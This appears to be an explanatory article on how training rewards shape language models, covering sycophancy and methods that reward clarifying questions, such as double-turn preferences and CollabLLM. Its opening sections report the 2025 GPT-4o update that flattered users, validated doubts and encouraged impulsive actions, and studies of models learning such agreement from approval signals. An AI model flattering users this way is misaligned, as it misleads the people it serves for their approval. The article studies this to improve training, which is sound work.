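The best-known case involving disagreement is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

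In training, OpenAI rates each response with a mixture of reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed memory and the data. OpenAI believes that together, these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

A thumbs-up records a user's approval at the moment they click. Users know what they meant, which outside annotators often don't, so their ratings should be good at catching replies that misread a question, such as by guessing the wrong sport for "football". But users usually click before acting on the advice, so their ratings are much worse at catching answers that are pleasant to read but harmful to follow.

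The checks before launch shared this weakness. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because of the users' reactions.

The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. In its second post, it promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when user tests look good, to add sycophancy tests to the release process, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

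The episode is good evidence that training on user approval can produce flattery, but it is not proof, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a version that differed only in the thumbs signal. The primary reward signal probably scored single responses too, since that is how OpenAI describes its training. If so, one reply-level score restrained the flattery and another encouraged it because they rewarded different things.

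### Do people reward agreement that serves them badly?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this on 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed or criticized the person's actions. In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with either an agreeable or a critical chatbot.

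In all three experiments, participants rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more inclined to return with similar questions. Participants who received agreeable replies felt more strongly that they were in the right and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the two experiments with imagined disputes and 10% lower in the one with real disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

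Because Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, the replies must have caused the difference in ratings. It is also reasonable to call the effect harmful in the imagined disputes. The live chats are harder to judge, since nobody established who was at fault, and someone who did nothing wrong may have little to apologise for. The experiments also used only approving and disapproving replies, with no neutral reply for comparison.

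In the live chats, participants gave their ratings after the whole conversation, and the agreeable chatbot still scored higher. A satisfaction score at the end of each conversation would therefore have kept the incentive to agree.

The preference data developers use may not be full of flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of human choices between pairs of replies. An AI grader rated both replies in each pair on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

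| Collection | Preferred reply agrees more | Same | Preferred reply agrees less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is real but modest, and much of it comes from cases in which the user was right. The results for mistaken moral or interpersonal claims are more worrying, and they vary a lot between datasets. Preferred replies were more agreeable by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF, but slightly less agreeable in Community Alignment. The choice of raters and the instructions they receive seem to matter a great deal.

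*ELEPHANT* (2025) found a similarly mixed picture in 1,404 requests for personal advice from three other collections. Preferred replies offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language. But they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, the failure that pushback is supposed to prevent.

### Changing the judge and nothing else

Unlike the evidence on disagreement so far, an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows what a judge's preferences do to a model in training. For values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, they wrote pairs of rubrics for an AI judge, one emphasising the value and the other suppressing it. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with GRPO for 1,000 steps under each rubric.

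The models trained under the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The rest of the training was the same, so the judge's criteria caused the difference. This is the best-controlled result on disagreement in this section, although the effect is small.

The researchers were also looking for this effect, and searched some 3,600 values for 20 that were likely to make a judge favour agreement. When they picked values at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment shows that an AI judge with well-meant instructions can teach a model to give in to users, but not how many judges in real use do so.

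### Demonstrations, benchmarks and product choices

The most serious rival explanation is that models learn these habits from demonstrations, before any judge compares their replies. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, could test this because the developers of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 had released a copy of each model after every stage of training. The researchers ran three tests of sycophancy on each copy. The table shows the average across the three models, with higher numbers meaning more sycophancy.

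| Test | Before fine-tuning | After demonstrations | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Almost all of the largest increase, which was in flattering advice, occurred during training on demonstrations. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by about 4 points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each training dataset evoked it. The datasets that evoked it most all consisted of demonstrations, though the researchers acknowledge that this measure does not prove causation.

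These results are hard to reconcile with the common claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in these three models. It may not be the main reason Mistral 7B asks few clarifying questions either, since the model rarely asked them even before DPO. It had few examples to learn from, as only about 12% of samples in UltraChat, the collection of demonstrations it was trained on, contain any question from the assistant.

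However, demonstrations may reflect the preferences of earlier raters. Developers often use existing models to write them, and OpenAI says its own come from "humans or existing models". If an earlier model had learned from its raters to answer immediately and agree, a new model that imitates it would pick up both habits without training on preference labels. Yang and colleagues' comparison would then count the raters' influence as an effect of the demonstrations. The comparison also provides little evidence about training on thumbs-up clicks, which may favour agreement more than the preference data for these open models does.

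Single-turn benchmarks may also discourage clarifying questions. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) removed either a necessary fact or the question itself from standard mathematics problems. One altered problem reads, in full, "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute." Five reasoning models asked for the missing information about 25% of the time, and about 50% when the prompt told them they could ask. When the prompt didn't, DeepSeek-R1 asked for the missing question in only 4% of the easier set of problems that lacked one.

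Developers train reasoning models largely on complete problems whose answers a program can check, where asking for information would earn no reward. This training could discourage questions even without a human or AI judge. Huang and colleagues did not vary this training, so their result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Like a judge that scores one reply at a time, the checking program doesn't measure a question's later effects.

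Some of the problem arises after training, from how a company sets up its product. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models with and without a short profile of the user placed just before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, more than twice the effect of their judge rubrics. Adding Wikipedia passages also made Su and Cardie's models less likely to ask questions, without any retraining, and many assistants now attach search results in a similar way.

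There is decent evidence that preference training can make a model worse at choosing when to ask, and that a judge's criteria can make it more agreeable. It is much less clear that either accounts for most of what users see. None of the training experiments above changed how many later turns the judge could consider. The Mistral 7B experiment varied the amount of preference training, and the Llama experiment varied the judge's criteria. To test the effect of ignoring later turns, researchers would have to keep the model, requests and criteria the same and change only whether the score accounts for those turns. Wu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues come closer to that by training models on both immediate and later rewards.

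## Labelling a question by the answer it leads to

The smallest fix for reply-level scoring is to delay the label by one exchange. Zhang and colleagues propose this for clarifying questions. Their label, a *double-turn preference*, ranks a clarifying question by the answer the model gives after the user responds to it. An annotator gets several candidate replies to one request. If a candidate is a question, the annotator responds to it, reads the model's next reply, and only then judges whether the model has met the request. The labels still rank replies to a single message, so a developer can use them in DPO as before.

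In the experiments, simulated users replaced the annotators. The procedure for one request is:

1. Take a question for which people have recorded one or more correct answers, y₁ to yₖ.
2. Create one simulated user for each answer, who expects that answer.
3. Have the policy write six candidate clarifying questions, and have a model trained to answer directly write one answer.
4. For each clarifying question, have a second model write each user's response. This model sees the answer the user expects.
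5. Have a third model give a final answer, ŷᵢ, from the request, the clarifying question and the user's response. This model does not see the expected answer.
6. Score the clarifying question by the share of users who get exactly the answer they expected:

score = (EM(ŷ₁, y₁) + … + EM(ŷₖ, yₖ)) / k

EM (exact match) is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. A direct answer gets its score in the same way, except that every user receives the same answer. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer ranks higher, to discourage unnecessary questions.

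A poster by Zhang and colleagues applies this to the request "Who is the highest paid football player?" In its example, two of the three users mean soccer and one means American football.

| Candidate reply | Soccer user | Soccer user | American football user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which sport the user means | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 |
| Names Cristiano Ronaldo | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Asks which time period the user means | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
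| Names Joe Burrow, an American football player | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The question about the time period is useless because every user responds "currently", and the model then names Ronaldo. The question ties with naming Ronaldo immediately, so the tie rule ranks it lower. With ordinary labels, two users would choose Ronaldo, one would choose Burrow and nobody would choose the useful question, so Ronaldo would win.

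Each user sees the later answer and marks every reply as a success or a failure instead of picking a favourite. Even after seeing the later answer, soccer fans could outvote the useful question if users had to pick one reply, as in the 60/40 example.

The scoring also has weaknesses. The tie rule barely penalizes asking. A question that satisfies 20 out of 20 users beats an answer that satisfies 19, even though 19 people had to respond to a question they didn't need. Because each distinct answer gets one simulated user, a rare reading also counts as much as a common one, as in the tests by Ta and colleagues.

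### What the new labels improved

Zhang and colleagues started with three base models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They first trained the models to write clarifying questions by imitating examples from GPT-4, then trained them with DPO on requests from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions with short answers. They tested the models on AmbigQA's test set of 1,960 questions. Of these, 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each, and 788 had a single answer.

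For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on the same candidate questions, but used Starling, an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, to rank them. The table shows F1, which combines the share of expected answers a system found with the share of its answers that were right. If a system asked a question, an answer counted only for the user whose response had led to it.

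| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, imitation only | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

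Double-turn labels beat single-turn labels by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Compared with imitation, single-turn labels added 2.4 points for Llama 2 but made little difference for the other two models.

These results came from separate models for asking and answering, whereas a chat assistant has to do both. When the researchers merged the two into one model, F1 fell to 28.7, 34.6 and 31.4. For Llama 2, that is barely above what the separate models scored with single-turn labels.

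The comparison holds the base model and the candidate questions fixed, so the labels must have caused the difference. But the labels differ in more than how many turns they take into account. Starling scored the questions without the next turn or the expected answers, while the double-turn score used both. A closer comparison would have given a judge the expected answers but had it score each question before any response.

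The candidates in this comparison were also all questions, so the result shows that single-turn scores are bad at picking the most useful question, but not whether they discourage asking. Testing that would require also using single-turn labels to train the model that chooses whether to ask, and the researchers report no such version.

The gains were also larger on unambiguous questions. For Llama 2, double-turn labels beat single-turn labels by 7.3 points on questions with one answer and by 2.5 points on ambiguous ones. The other two models showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general.

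A less favorable explanation is that the simulated user gives the model hints. The simulator is given the expected answer, and the researchers discarded its responses only if they contained that answer in full. In one example, the user asks when the film *Sea of Monsters* came out. The model asks whether they mean the 2013 or the 2022 release, the user says 2013, and the model gives the correct date in August 2013. Without the exchange, a model had answered March 2010. A real person who asks when a film came out may well not know the year.

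The training data probably encouraged this. Only about 10% of the training questions in NQ-Open have more than one distinct answer, so most questions produce a single simulated user. For these, a clarifying question can beat a direct answer only by helping the model find an answer it would otherwise have missed. Some of the 4 to 6 points may therefore reflect skill at getting hints from the simulated user.

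### Deciding when to ask

The systems that could choose whether to ask a question averaged 1.56 to 1.61 replies per conversation after double-turn training, so they asked one about 60% of the time. After imitation alone, they averaged between 1.12 and 1.43 replies.

Zhang and colleagues measured these decisions in two ways. Under the first, a model should answer directly when the request has one reading and its direct answer is right, and ask otherwise. The three models scored 59% to 64%, about 4 to 6 points better than if they had asked equally often but at random. However, these small models rarely answer correctly without help, so a model that always asked would probably score around 90%, and the measure barely tests whether a model avoids unnecessary questions.

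The other measure compares the decisions with people's labels of which questions are ambiguous. Here the models scored about 54%, only 2 to 3 points above random. For Llama 2, a separate classifier trained on such labels reached 59%, but using its decisions gave slightly worse answers. This may be because asking about an ambiguous request doesn't help if the model can't use the user's reply.

Still, double-turn labels did more to teach these models what to ask than when to ask. When questions were timed at random, Llama 2's F1 fell only from 24.3 to 23.4. Sending a random 44% of requests to the model that always answers, and the rest to the one that always asks, would score higher, at about 28. By the same calculation, random mixing would also score higher for Llama 3 and Gemma.

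More recent models still have trouble with both. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on AmbigQA with a simulated user who corrected wrong guesses. Both models mostly answered immediately, and made 0.81 and 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation, respectively. Instructing GPT-5.4 to ask about ambiguity cut its wrong assumptions to 0.28. But the model then repeated questions 1.83 times per conversation, up from 0.12, and its final accuracy fell from 63% to 60%.

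### Scoring questions by a good final response

Exact matching works only for answers a few words long. Earlier in 2024, *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al.) scored questions about open-ended requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview.

They began with 110 invented people, one of them an astrophysicist at a remote research station in the Andes. GPT-4 read a person's profile and a request, then wrote a personalised "gold" response. The model in training, Mistral 7B, saw only the request. It could ask up to three questions of another model that played the person. The score of the resulting conversation *s* was

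score(s) = log p₀(g | t, s)

where *t* is the request, *g* is the gold response and p₀ is the probability according to the original, untrained model. If the questions reveal that the user is an astrophysicist in a remote place, a response about discussing recent research and checking the internet connection becomes more probable. Because the scoring model stays frozen, the policy can improve its score only by getting more useful information into the conversation.

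For each person and request, the researchers simulated ten conversations, kept the highest-scoring one, and fine-tuned the original model on the conversations they had kept. They then repeated the process with the new model.

Training on the questions alone made the model worse, and it kept asking questions instead of answering. Adding GPT-4's gold responses as final turns taught the model to make up details, because GPT-4 had seen the whole profile and its responses included details that had never come up in the conversation.

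Andukuri and colleagues avoided both problems by having the previous version of the model write a response at the end of each selected conversation and adding it to the training data. The new version therefore practised answering using only what the user had told it, and its responses stayed close to those the model already gave. Training on these responses replaces an explicit penalty on how far the distribution of responses shifts.

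After two rounds of training, GPT-4 judged the trained model's responses better than the original model's on 72% of tasks. Better questions seem to explain only part of this improvement. When the original model wrote the final response from the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57% and then fell back to 50%. Most of the improvement probably came from learning to use what the user had said. The method also doesn't teach a model when to stop asking questions, because the researchers varied the length of the conversations at random.

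Zhang and colleagues tried a similar likelihood score on their own task. It did worse than exact matching for all three models, and worse than single-turn preferences for Llama 2 (27.2 against 28.3). This may be because a question can make the right answer more probable without making it the answer the model gives.

### Weak follow-up answers and longer exchanges

Under double-turn labels, a good question gets no credit if the model misuses the response. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, show how often this might happen. They fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about companies' financial data. Before training, the models almost never asked about ambiguous requests, and afterwards they did so about 70% of the time. But when they asked, one model's final answers were right only 28% of the time and the other's only 18%.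 Some of the wrong answers came from asking the wrong question, and the study does not separate these from failures to use the response.

A method that gives partial credit, and allows up to three questions, comes from Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* They reward each question by how much the user's response raises the log-probability of the correct answer under a frozen model:

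gain = log p₀(y | conversation with the response) − log p₀(y | conversation without it)

The final answer earns a separate reward. A further bonus or penalty depends on whether the model asked a clarifying question and whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous. Li and colleagues removed these parts one at a time on PACIFIC, training each version once.

| Reward | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | F1 |
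|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 9% | 4% | 0.683 |
| Final answer and gain | 17% | 4% | 0.736 |
| Final answer and ambiguity bonus | 76% | 17% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |

Rewarding the final answer hardly taught the model to ask, even though a useful question would have improved that answer. The model never asked in tests before reinforcement learning, and training sampled only five conversations per request, so most groups of five probably contained no question to reward. This problem arises when earlier training has made questions rare. The ambiguity bonus largely solved it, but someone must label which requests are ambiguous.

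### Prices for asking, and longer outputs

The tie rule puts almost no penalty on asking a question. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* instead uses explicit penalties, which are stated in the model's prompt. The reward is accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100, minus α for a question and β for each word of the final answer. As α rose from 0 to 20, the share of AmbigQA conversations in which the trained model asked a question fell from 55% to 18%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the penalties without this training, asked more often as α rose.

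The model could also cover several readings in one answer, an option Zhang and colleagues had left for future work. For the football request, naming both Ronaldo and Burrow might be better than guessing or asking. On ambiguous requests, the trained model scored an F1 of 19.9 on AmbigQA and 65.7 on PACIFIC, compared with 14.3 and 52.3 for always answering directly. It still could ask only one question and needed gold answers for training.

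Other researchers handle tasks that need more than a short factual answer by splitting a good result into parts. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) scores a piece of writing by the share of checklist items it satisfies, and rewards questions that get information the assistant didn't already have.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) started with detailed descriptions of photographs. They hid between 1 and 15 details and had a model rewrite the rest as a user's request for an image. The assistant asked questions and then wrote a final description, and its reward was the share of hidden details that the description included. With one question per hidden detail, training raised this share from 28% to 78%. Training made almost no difference when the assistant couldn't ask questions,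 so the improvement came from the questions and not from better guessing.

This study also tested the trained assistant with people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to reproduce a photograph by describing it and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The final images were also closer to the target. But the questions and answers were longer, adding about 70 words of dialogue to each round.

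### Dependence on a known right answer

All these methods need a known good result for training. If a finished description already exists, hiding some of its details is an easy way to get one. A model can also write its own gold responses. In experiments by Andukuri and colleagues, Llama 3 8B won 65% of comparisons with its untrained version when it filled every role, and 66% when GPT-4 wrote the gold responses. But to write them itself, Llama 3 still had to read a complete profile of the user.

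None of this work deals with users who are still making up their minds. Each simulated user has a fixed goal before the conversation starts, and the participants in the photograph study could look at their target throughout. Someone planning a holiday may discover what they want only after seeing a few options. Such a user has no fixed answer to compare with, and a question may be useful because it changes what they want. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to preferences that change during a conversation.

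The method also handles pushback badly, for a related reason. If an annotator with a cold expects the name of an antibiotic, a double-turn label based on that expectation will reward the model for naming one, and the annotator won't discover the mistake in one more exchange.

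## Scoring a reply by simulated continuations of the conversation

A double-turn preference takes one further exchange into account, which is enough to find out which kind of football a user means. Writing an article or a program with an assistant usually takes more exchanges. The user may settle the tone in the first and the length in the second, and only then notice that a section is missing. CollabLLM, a training method that Wu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, scores a reply by what happens over several further exchanges. A language model plays the user, so nobody has to wait for real conversations to finish.

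### An average over possible futures

Wu and colleagues call their score the *multiturn-aware reward*. For a reply aₜ to a history hₜ, and a user with goal g, it is

MR(hₜ, aₜ | g) = E[R(τ | g) | hₜ, aₜ]

As before, R is the reward for the whole conversation τ, and the average runs over all the ways it might continue. This average is the action value of the reply for a user with that goal. Nobody can calculate it exactly, so the method uses a Monte Carlo estimate, which is the mean score of a few simulated continuations.

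To limit computation, each continuation stops after at most *w* further turns, where a turn is a user message and the assistant's reply to it. This limit is called the *forward window*. With *w* = 0, there is no continuation, and the score is an ordinary immediate reward.

Wu and colleagues argue that simulation separates cause from correlation better than scoring finished conversations does. Successful conversations might contain more questions only because patient users tolerate questions and also get better results. CollabLLM tries different replies at the same point in the same conversation, so any consistent difference in outcome must come from the reply.

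The estimate also depends on which model writes the assistant's later replies. GPT-4o played the assistant when Wu and colleagues generated their stored training data, so a question's score reflected what GPT-4o could do with the user's response. A smaller model trained on those scores may learn to ask for information it can't use well. In the versions that simulate new conversations during training, the model being trained takes part itself, which should reduce this mismatch.

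### What counts as a good conversation

The conversation-level reward has three parts:

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

To compute the task score, the method extracts the last version of the document, program or answer from the conversation and compares it with a known good one. A poor early draft therefore doesn't count against the assistant if later exchanges fix it.

The second part is a penalty for the text the user has to read and write, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Wu and colleagues set λ, the penalty per token, to 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for coding and mathematics. The penalty can't exceed 1, so for coding and mathematics it stops growing at 2,000 tokens. Every model they tested averaged more than that per mathematics conversation, so extra length probably didn't increase the penalty towards the end of many of these conversations.

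For the third part, an AI judge rates *interactivity* on a three-step scale, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Under the rubric, an engaging assistant that "asks all relevant questions" gets the top rating, and one that asks few gets the lowest. Asking questions therefore raises the reward directly, whether or not the questions improve the result. Interactivity also has as much weight as correctness. If two conversations about a mathematics problem are equally long, one with a wrong answer and the highest interactivity rating gets the same reward as one with a right answer and the lowest rating.

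### The training loop

One round of training works as follows:

1. The assistant model writes several candidate replies to the same conversation history.
2. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, responds to each candidate, and the conversation continues for up to *w* turns.
3. The simulation repeats to give several continuations per candidate. Wu and colleagues used three, with *w* = 2.
4. The conversation-level reward scores every continuation, and each candidate gets the average of its scores.
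5. The averages become training data or rewards.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the best candidate at each turn to build example conversations. DPO pairs a high-scoring candidate with a low-scoring one. PPO uses the average scores as rewards. Wu and colleagues trained one model by supervised fine-tuning and another by DPO, both on stored conversations. They then continued training the first with PPO and the second with DPO, simulating new continuations as the models changed.

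The simulated user has the full goal and, for a writing task, the finished article. But it is instructed to start with a vague request, make little effort and sometimes make mistakes, such as typing "climate chnge". Clarifying questions are therefore more valuable with this user than with people who mostly say what they want.

### A question and an answer, scored by hand

Suppose a user asks who won the football championship last year, meaning American football. One candidate reply names the soccer champion, and the other asks which sport the user means. The scores below are invented but use the reward above, with λ = 0.0005 and three continuations per reply.

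| Reply | What happens next | Task score | Token penalty | Interactivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the soccer champion | The user corrects the sport and gets the right name | 1 | −0.15 | 0.5 | 1.35 |
| Names the soccer champion | The same | 1 | −0.15 | 0.5 | 1.35 |
| Names the soccer champion | The user believes the answer | 0 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Asks which sport | The user names the sport and gets the right name, all three times | 1 | −0.10 | 1 | 1.90 |

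The answer scores 1.05 on average and the question 1.90, so training would make the model more likely to ask the question. The 0.85-point difference consists of 0.33 from better results, 0.02 from shorter conversations and 0.50 from interactivity.

If the user meant soccer, the answer is right every time and scores 1 − 0.05 + 0.5 = 1.45. The question still scores 1.90, although it only delayed a correct answer. Without the interactivity term, the answer would score higher, 0.95 to 0.90, as it should for this user.

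However, removing the interactivity term would bring back the aggregation problem. If 60% of users mean soccer, the question averages 0.90 without the term and the answer averages 0.79. But the answer still scores higher in 60% of the comparisons, so DPO would train the model to answer. PPO could train it to ask, because PPO uses the sizes of the scores.

The problem is probably smaller in the tasks Wu and colleagues chose. A program or an article has many unstated requirements, and a first guess seldom meets them all, so a good question should help most users.

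### What the simulations cost

With three continuations of two turns each, scoring one candidate reply requires up to six simulated user messages, six more assistant replies and three conversation scores. Eight candidates require up to 48 messages and 48 replies, plus 24 scores, while a reply-level judge would need only eight scores.

The stored training conversations had 7,457 turns. Each turn had at least two candidate replies, so scoring them all took at least about 45,000 continuations.

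Three continuations also give a noisy estimate. Suppose one reply leads to success 80% of the time and another 50% of the time. If replies are scored only on success, three continuations of each will rank the worse reply first about 10% of the time and produce a tie about 25% of the time. More continuations would reduce the noise but require proportionally more compute.

A longer window also takes more computation, while a short one misses late benefits. The stored conversations averaged about five turns, so a two-turn window covers most of what follows an early clarifying question, but it may miss the benefit of a lesson plan that helps six turns later. No window can capture benefits that come after the conversation ends, as those of pushback often do.

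### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on three tasks. In the tests, the simulated user wanted one of 100 articles from the website Medium, one of 600 programs, or the solution to one of 200 hard mathematics problems. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the final document's wording matches the original article. The last column gives the interactivity scores for the three tasks in order, also out of 100.

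| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code (pass rate) | Mathematics (correct) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46, 22, 44 |
| The same, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62, 34, 46 |
| CollabLLM, supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68, 42, 58 |
| CollabLLM, PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78, 41, 52 |
| CollabLLM, DPO on stored conversations | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 82, 47, 50 |
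| CollabLLM, DPO with new simulations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92, 52, 60 |

Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM improved task performance by 18.5% on average, a relative gain that compares the last row with the prompted model. The absolute gains are 1.8 BLEU points in document editing, 2 percentage points in coding and 4 in mathematics. The mathematics gain amounts to eight of 200 problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But all four trained models beat the prompted one on all three tasks, which makes it less likely that the whole improvement is due to chance.

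The cause of the improvement is less clear. The CollabLLM models were trained further on these tasks, partly on conversations in which GPT-4o played the assistant, while the comparison models were not. Some of the gain could therefore come from exposure to the tasks or from imitating a stronger model, rather than from the multiturn-aware reward.

The trained models may also have had different instructions from plain Llama. The paper's appendix includes a system prompt for an assistant that "always asks for clarification rather than making assumptions". If the trained models kept this prompt during testing, it would explain part of their lead.

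The largest improvements are in interactivity, with an average relative gain of 46.3%, but interactivity is also part of the reward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the tests, but using another model as judge doesn't make the measure independent if the goal is still to be interactive. The rise from 46 to 92 in document editing shows that the model learned to do what was rewarded, not that users got more of what they needed. The 13.3% average drop in tokens has the same weakness, though shorter conversations are more clearly useful in themselves.

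The task scores are low by current standards. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 91.7% of the problems in a small run on the mathematics task. On the coding task, this stronger model passed only 6.7% when given the full conversation, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B in 2025. Capability alone doesn't seem to be enough when a program has to meet requirements the user hasn't mentioned.

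### Does looking ahead make the difference?

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of later turns by comparing six rewards on the document task. Three scored only the immediate reply: an AI judge's helpfulness rating, the task score, and the task score combined with the token penalty and interactivity. The other three were multiturn-aware rewards with *w* = 1, 2 and 3. The combined immediate reward uses the same criteria as the multiturn-aware rewards and differs only in excluding later turns.

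Wu and colleagues conclude that the multiturn-aware rewards did better on all their measures, and that a longer window generally helped. They chose *w* = 2 as a compromise between benefit and computation. But the BLEU scores for all six rewards lie between 36.5 and 37.3. When Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, ran an untrained model three times on a version of this task, its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 0.8-point gap between the best and worst rewards is therefore weak evidence that looking ahead improved the documents.

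The other measures varied more, with interactivity ranging from 0.54 to 0.70 and conversation length from about 1,840 to 2,190 tokens, so looking ahead does seem to have changed how the assistant worked with the user. BLEU may also fail to detect better documents, since it compares each one with a single article, and a good article on the same subject could use quite different words. The experiment covers only one task, though, and the paper has no equivalent experiment for coding or mathematics, where it is easier to tell if the result is right.

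A coding example shows how the rewards can conflict. The user wants a function that uses NLTK, a Python library for processing language, to split a text file into words. Response A immediately provides code, but the code also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. Response B asks which NLTK version and word-splitting tool the user has in mind, and how to handle errors. It also says it will keep the punctuation unless the user objects.

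The helpfulness judge scored A higher. The task score was zero for both, because A's code was wrong and B contained no code. The combined immediate reward was slightly higher for B, and the gap was much larger in the multiturn-aware rewards, especially with *w* = 2 or 3. The user replied to B with the missing details and received a program that passed every test. After A, the user corrected some assumptions, but the final program was still wrong.

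The helpfulness judge's mistake shows the horizon problem almost in isolation. The judge's prompt included the user's intent, so it didn't have to guess what the user wanted, and there was no group of raters interpreting the request differently. But it was instructed to rate whether the response itself gave enough useful information, so a question was bound to look incomplete.

The combined immediate reward already ranked B first in this example, so the interactivity term can favour a question even without looking ahead. B also asked which version of NLTK the user had, which wasn't useful because the user didn't know.

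### Asking when the request is clear

To test whether the habit carries over to other tasks, Wu and colleagues ran the model they had trained on coding on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories. Some of the questions are ambiguous. In one story, a child visits the zoo with their grandparents and later goes home. The question "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child.

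| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers when the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

The test counts only whether the model asked or answered, so an incorrect answer to a clear question still counts as a success in the last column. Training more than tripled how often the model asked for clarification on ambiguous questions, but it also nearly tripled how often the model asked unnecessarily on clear ones, from 9.6% to 27.7%.

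The training taught the model something about when to ask, rather than just to ask more often, and that carried over from coding to stories. If plain Llama had asked extra questions at random until it asked on 52.8% of the ambiguous items, it would also have asked on about 49% of the clear ones.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often requests are ambiguous. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, CollabLLM does better than plain Llama only when more than 33% of requests are ambiguous, and better than GPT-4o only above 38%. Its average accuracy across the two categories, weighted equally, was the highest of the three at 62.6%. But GPT-4o scored higher on macro F1 (56.6 against 55.1), which also accounts for how often a decision to ask was right.

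The training environment probably explains the unnecessary questions. The simulated users were designed to start with vague requests, and the interactivity rating rewarded questions, so the model had little chance to learn that some requests already include all the necessary details.

### The study with people

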